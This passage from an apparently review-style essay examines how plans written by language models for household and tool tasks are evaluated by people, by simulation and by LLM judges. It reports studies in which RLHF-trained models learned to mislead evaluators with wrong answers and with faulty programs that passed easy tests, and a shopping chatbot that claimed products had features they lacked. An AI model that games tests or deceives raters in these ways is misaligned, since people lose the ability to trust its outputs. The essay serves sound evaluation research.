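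Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. In a separate test, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than a refusal to answer did. Household plans leave less room for a bias toward assertive answers, because every step is a short command. But Parsel's more natural wording could still have given it an advantage.

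The problem gets worse when developers train a model on people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The study compared paid evaluators' verdicts on answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems with known correct results. Training hardly improved the outputs, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With one version of the training, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about passages, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

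The evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it. They typically wrote a few simple tests, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass them all. This was partly by design, because training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. The result still shows that running something is not enough to establish that it works if the test is too easy. Running a household plan once in a tidy simulated flat, with the fridge closed and nothing in the character's hands, is also an easy test.

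For everyday activities, the closest evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people used language model agents for six tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and people could step in at either stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved during execution. A plan that merely seemed plausible easily led people to misjudge how far to trust the agent.

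### Judging after the plan has run

Ratings can change a great deal once people learn what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Language models stood in for the human raters during training. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their needs.

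| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots looked equally good. Afterwards their scores differed by more than a point, because the lower-scoring chatbot had often claimed that products had features they lacked. The effect is probably larger than it would be for household plans, since shoppers couldn't check those claims, whereas a reader can at least think through the steps of a chore.

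*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to code. Its website runs programs written by two anonymous models and lets people try the results before voting. In the paper's example, the code for two photo gallery pages looks equally reasonable, but only one produces a good page. Both results appear at the same time so that people don't reward the faster model. The researchers didn't collect votes from people who had only read the code, so the study illustrates the benefit of running code but doesn't measure how much it improves people's judgement.

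RoboArena compares controllers on real robots. An evaluator arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs two controllers in turn from matching starting positions, without knowing which is which. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons. After each one, evaluators also ran the other five controllers on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the comparisons matched the ranking from all the runs better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the comparisons had an advantage because they came from the same tasks and evaluators as the full set of runs, and the conventional test didn't.

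In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference disagreed with their own progress scores. In one case, both robots put a cup on the table, but one of them then kept grabbing at it. However, if evaluators prefer a robot that moves quickly and decisively even when its work is no better, their preference could reflect a bias similar to the one towards assertive text.

For household plans, watching the plans being carried out would fix several weaknesses of Parsel's survey. Participants would see if the television stayed off or, if the simulator drew it, the fridge door was left open. They would compare actions instead of sentences, so differences in wording would no longer matter, and they could not fill in a missing step in their heads. It would still be unclear what "Entertain" means, and people may rate a good plan lower because of clumsy animation or a robot's weak grip. Asking about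 the plan and the performance separately, as Ahn and colleagues did, partly addresses this new source of error.

Researchers rely on reading plans mainly because carrying them out takes money, time and equipment. Planorama cost $4,000 for questions that took at most three minutes each. Zhuo and colleagues ran their website for five months and gathered about 14,000 conversations, but only 4,731 yielded usable votes. RoboArena needed robots at seven institutions, and people had to reset the scene for every comparison. A trained operator also has to test each new controller first, ready to stop it before it damages something. To encourage researchers to keep evaluating, RoboArena gives them one comparison of their own controller for each one they run for others.

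This takes much less time with a simulator. If each plan takes a minute to play, 100 rankings of three plans take five hours to watch, spread over 20 people. Where the simulator can't animate a step, researchers could show participants a list of what the plan changed, such as "television: off; character: on sofa". Liang and colleagues' results suggest that even simulated outcomes can be useful, as long as the system under test can't influence them. In a real home, though, an owner who wants to stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave has to judge the plan before it runs.

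## Can language models do the judging instead?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. It can read a plan in seconds, so it could take over much of the work that annotators have done. How well it judges depends a lot on whether it has a correct solution to compare the plan with, and requests such as "Decorate it" don't come with one. In one 2026 test, the best judge agreed with people on 92% of plans when it had a correct solution and on 81% when it didn't.

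### Four ways to use a judge

Suppose the task is "Watch TV", and the plan has the character sit on the sofa and watch without switching the television on. The simplest method is to give a language model the task and the plan and ask whether the plan would work. The model must then infer what the task requires. If it is also given a reference plan, it can detect that "switch on TV" is missing, but it may also reject a good plan that uses the remote control.

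A third method is to score the plan against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. Alternatively, the judge can compare two plans and pick the better one. As with any ranking, the better plan may still leave the television off. Comparison may also not help with plans of similar quality. On Planorama's pairs, language models that hadn't followed the plans did little better than chance.

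### With and without a reference answer

The 92% and 81% come from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks call for software tools instead of a robot, for example to read text from a photo and do sums with it. The researchers labelled 720 plans as correct or incorrect, and five language models judged the same plans with reference answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, also judged them without references.

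The published scores are detailed enough to work out how many mistakes of each kind the judges made. People accepted 413 of the plans and rejected 307.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Correct plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 12 of 413 | 44 of 307 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89.6% | 33 of 413 | 42 of 307 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 54 of 413 | 28 of 307 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 40 of 413 | 114 of 307 |
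| Qwen3-VL 235B | 75.1% | 91 of 413 | 88 of 307 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 42 of 413 | 96 of 307 |

Gemini 3 Pro accepted 14% of the wrong plans with the references and 31% without them. The judge with the highest agreement isn't always the best choice. GPT-5 accepted fewer wrong plans than Gemini 3 Pro, and if a robot is about to act on a plan, accepting a bad one is usually worse than rejecting a good one.

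The 92% is probably a little too high. Sun and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro because it did best on these same 720 plans. They also labelled the plans themselves and compared them with the references while doing so, so the judge and the people were partly relying on the same references.

Reference answers can be wrong, too. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, inspected a Google benchmark on scheduling and travel. Some calendar problems had several valid answers, but the benchmark listed only one. The reference answers to trip problems counted a travel day as a day in both places, so GPT-5 lost marks for counting it only in the place of departure. The human-written VirtualHome plans have similar faults.

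Two other studies fit the same pattern. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between people and a judge with grading notes on what an agent should achieve, although it counts every case that people called ambiguous as agreement. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), judges assessed whether an agent's plan for testing its own explanation was sound. Kappa was 0.48, and people didn't agree with one another well on this either, so the researchers left the question out of their official scores. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa in Sun and colleagues' test works out at 0.84 with references and 0.60 without.

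### Plans that are right but different

A judge with a reference might reject any plan that uses another method. Sun and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the judge to assess whether a plan would solve the task, and not to count departures from the reference as errors. They then looked at 54 correct plans that used a different method and 213 that followed the reference.

Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 92.6% of the plans that used a different method from the reference and 98.1% of the others. It made four mistakes in each group, so it may slightly penalize plans for using another method, but there are too few mistakes to be sure. GPT-5 had the opposite pattern, agreeing with people on 96.3% of the different plans and 90.1% of the others. A language model judge would probably pass the kettle plan for making coffee even if the reference used a coffee maker, whereas LCS gave that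 pair 0.18.

The test can only detect a judge that is too strict. All 54 plans were correct, so a judge that accepted every plan would have scored 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.4% on them, but it accepted 37% of the wrong plans in the full set.

### Scoring household plans against a rubric

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge plans for 307 household tasks, such as opening a jar with a stuck lid. Some tools are missing and the user dislikes some methods, but the planner is told about each constraint only after it proposes a plan that breaks it. Three language models score each plan from 1 to 5 on a set of criteria, and a plan passes only if it averages at least 4 on every criterion.

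To test the judges, eight PhD-level annotators scored the final plans from 240 runs on eight criteria, with one annotator per run. The annotator's score exactly matched the judges' average at least 60% of the time on every criterion except physical plausibility and effectiveness.

Effectiveness and physical plausibility matter most for correctness. A plan is effective if it would accomplish the task if every step succeeded, which is close to the definition of a correct plan. It is physically plausible if its actions would have the effects it relies on. VirtualHome's rules determine those effects for simulated actions, but here the judge has to know how ice, glass and wet cloth behave. The other criteria, such as whether the steps are concrete and in a sensible order, are easier to score from the text alone.

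A plan can do well on those and still be useless. Asked to fix a lamp with damaged wiring, GPT-5 planned to tie a bag over the plug, write a warning on it and store the lamp in a box. The steps are safe, specific and easy to follow, but the judges rightly gave the plan 1.33 for effectiveness because the lamp is still broken. For juicing an orange, GPT-5 proposed freezing the segments for four hours and letting them drip into a glass from a pair of chopsticks. The judges gave that plan 2.00 for physical plausibility. Liu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the judges miss such failures.

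An exact match is a strict test, because three judges who give 5, 5 and 4 average 4.67, which no annotator could match. More than 80% of all the scores were within one point of the annotator's. But one point can decide whether a plan passes. The pass mark is 4, so a plan that a person scores 3 for effectiveness would pass if the judges gave it 4.

The judges also seemed to agree closely with one another, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 on each criterion. However, Liu and colleagues appear to have calculated this from the scores for each planning model as a whole, which would hide much of the disagreement over individual plans.

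### Looking for the faulty step

A judge can also check a plan line by line and suggest changes. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested this on 1,408 actions from a dataset of people doing household tasks in a simulator. The judges marked actions to remove and named any that were missing. Recall is the share of the real errors a judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were right.

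| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% |

The language models did far better than the rule-based program. They detected errors such as switching off a microwave that had never been on, or slicing the bread but never making the sandwich. The best judge still missed one error in five. If it has an 80% chance of finding each error independently, it will find every error in a three-error plan only about half the time. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised the share of errors found to as much as 90%. The labels are uncertain because Hariharan and colleagues had to decide which actions were necessary, a judgment they acknowledge was partly subjective.

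In one of the false alarms, a person setting a dinner table picked up a plate and put it on the table, then did the same with a second plate. The judge marked the second set of actions for removal as a repetition. The list of actions called both objects "Plate", so the text did not show that they were different. Numbering the objects, as VirtualHome does, would have prevented this mistake.

Judging should be easier once a step has run, because the result is visible. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used a small model, gpt-5-nano, to judge whether agents carrying out tasks on websites had completed each subgoal and, at the end, the whole task. The researchers reviewed 50 verdicts of each kind and agreed with 41 of the subgoal verdicts and 43 of the final ones. With so few cases, the 95% intervals for the agreement rates are wide, at 69–90% and 74–93%.

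Errors in step checks also add up. The human-written plans in this study had about three subgoals each. If each check is right 82% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 55% of the time.

### Does a judge need to be able to solve the task?

La Malfa and colleagues object that unless an LLM judge is known to be better than the model it is judging, it may be unable to solve the task, and so unable to tell whether a solution is right.

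A short program can check plans it could never have found, but it is given the rules and the goal explicitly. A judge needs much of the knowledge that goes into writing the plan, because it must decide what "Wash teeth" requires and whether each step would work.

Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because four of their judges also took the planning test:

| Model | Wrote a correct full plan | Agreed with people as a judge |
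|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.8% | 75.1% |

The weakest planner was also the weakest judge, as the objection predicts. But Qwen3-VL could write a correct full plan only about a fifth of the time and still agreed with people on three quarters of the plans, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three times as successful at planning but hardly better at judging. So planning ability probably helps a model judge plans, but it doesn't fully explain how well the model judges them. Four models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, particularly since Gemini 3 Pro graded the planning test.

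All four judges were given reference answers, which contain much of the solution. The objection should matter more when judges have no references. The only result for that case is Gemini 3 Pro's 80.8%, which is well above chance, but Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the better planners.

La Malfa and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was inconsistent as a judge. When it compared the same GPT-5.4 plans with the reference answers three times, GPT-5.4's measured success rate varied by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven kinds of problem, and by as much as 12. The largest variation was on problems about arranging to meet friends, of which GPT-5.4 solved 85% and GPT-5-mini 24%, as one would expect from the objection. But the results also varied by 6 to 10 points on the PlanBench problems, where GPT-5-mini was the better planner. A single round of this judging therefore can't establish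 that one planner is five points better than another.

### Favouring its own output

Language models tend to favour their own output, for example when they judge summaries, so a model may rate its own plans too highly.

Sun and colleagues found little sign of this bias in a judge given reference answers. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, accepted 3.3 percentage points more of its own plans than people did, but it overrated most planners. The average difference across all 12 was 3.9 points, and the largest overrating was 8.3. Each planner seems to have had 60 plans in the sample, so 3.3 points is only two plans, and the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

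Even a small bias can matter when two planners are close. People put GPT-5 about eight points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but the lead was about three points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge. That difference is three plans and may well be luck. Aghzal and colleagues took a bigger risk by using gpt-5-nano to judge its own output and that of two other models. gpt-5-nano came out ahead, and they don't report how often they agreed with its verdicts on each model separately.

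### When the raters are wrong too

Most of these figures compare judges with people, who also make mistakes about plans. Suppose a person's yes-or-no verdicts are right a share $h$ of the time and the judge agrees with the person a share $A$ of the time. The judge's own accuracy can then lie anywhere from

$$h + A - 1 \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - |h - A|.$$

If the person is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with them 92% of the time, the judge could be right anywhere from 82% to 98% of the time. It would be 82% if the judge repeats all of the person's mistakes and is wrong whenever they disagree, and 98% if the person is wrong and the judge is right whenever they disagree.

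A language model and a person are quite likely to make the same mistakes when judging plans. Language models learned from human writing, which seldom mentions walking to the fridge before opening it, so a model may fill in a missing step just as a human reader does. In this example, the model's and the person's errors can't all be independent, because even a perfect judge would agree with the person only 90% of the time.

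A judge can also agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable, if people don't agree much themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule-based program to check whether agents had carried out the steps of their plans in order. On 100 runs of household games, the program's kappa with two annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.35. The program did about as well as a person, but agreement was low in all three comparisons.

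A more informative test of a judge is whether its scores predict which plans succeed when run. Oota and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, the text games in which a program checks whether the goal has been met. A language model, Gemma-4-26B, graded plans by two other models from 0 to 3 on how well they suited the task. The correlation between grade and success was at most 0.181 for any model and planning method, so the grades explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. For DeepSeek-V4, one of the two models, two methods tied for the highest average grade, 2.84, and succeeded in 64% and 48% of games. The method with the lowest average grade, 2.53, succeeded in 91%.

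Poor judging may not explain all of this. Most grades were near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to compare with success. The most successful method also tried several plans per game and kept the most promising attempt, and agents given a plan as text often departed from it. Still, choosing among these plans by grade would have brought almost no benefit.

Scores become even harder to interpret when a planner revises its work to meet the judge's criticisms. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro criticise plans for 200 tasks from a test of conversational agents. Three planning models each revised their plans once, and the same procedure scored them again. The share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 41 percentage points, while the agents' average reward for carrying out the tasks rose by only 0.03 to 0.07, from about 0.6. The criticism seems to have helped, but much less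 than the judge's scores suggest.

### Combining programs, judges and people

Sun and colleagues used all three kinds of check to build their benchmark, starting with the one that takes the least effort. A program first rejected any example that had a missing field or called a tool that didn't exist. A language model then checked that the request and the tools were realistic, and looked for six kinds of error in the solution, such as misreading the goal or skipping a prerequisite. Finally, two of three researchers independently reviewed each of the 1,109 full-plan tasks, and the third settled any disagreement. If one researcher corrected a task by hand, another had to recheck it.

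Another way to reduce errors is to use two judges and count only the lower score, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* does. This lets fewer wrong answers through but also rejects more good ones.

For household plans, a program could check executability first, then the goal condition if the task has one. An LLM judge could assess the remaining plans, preferably with a reference plan or a short list of what must be true at the end. People would then check a sample of its verdicts.

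The sample can also correct the judge's overall figure. Let $a$ be the share of plans that the judge accepts, $v$ the share of those that people find correct, and $u$ the share of the rejected plans that people find correct. The corrected success rate is

$$av + (1 - a)u.$$

In Sun and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 61.8% of the plans. People considered 90.1% of the accepted plans and 4.4% of the rejected plans correct. The formula gives 57.4%, the share that people accepted. If people check only a sample, $v$ and $u$ are only estimates, but people have to read far fewer plans. They need to check both accepted and rejected plans, separately for each planner, because Gemini 3 Pro overrated one planner by 8 points and underrated another by 2.

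This correction can only align the judge with the people who check it. If those people only read the plans, they may overlook the same missing steps as the judge. Since the sample is small, it may be practical to run the sampled plans in a simulator and have people judge the results.
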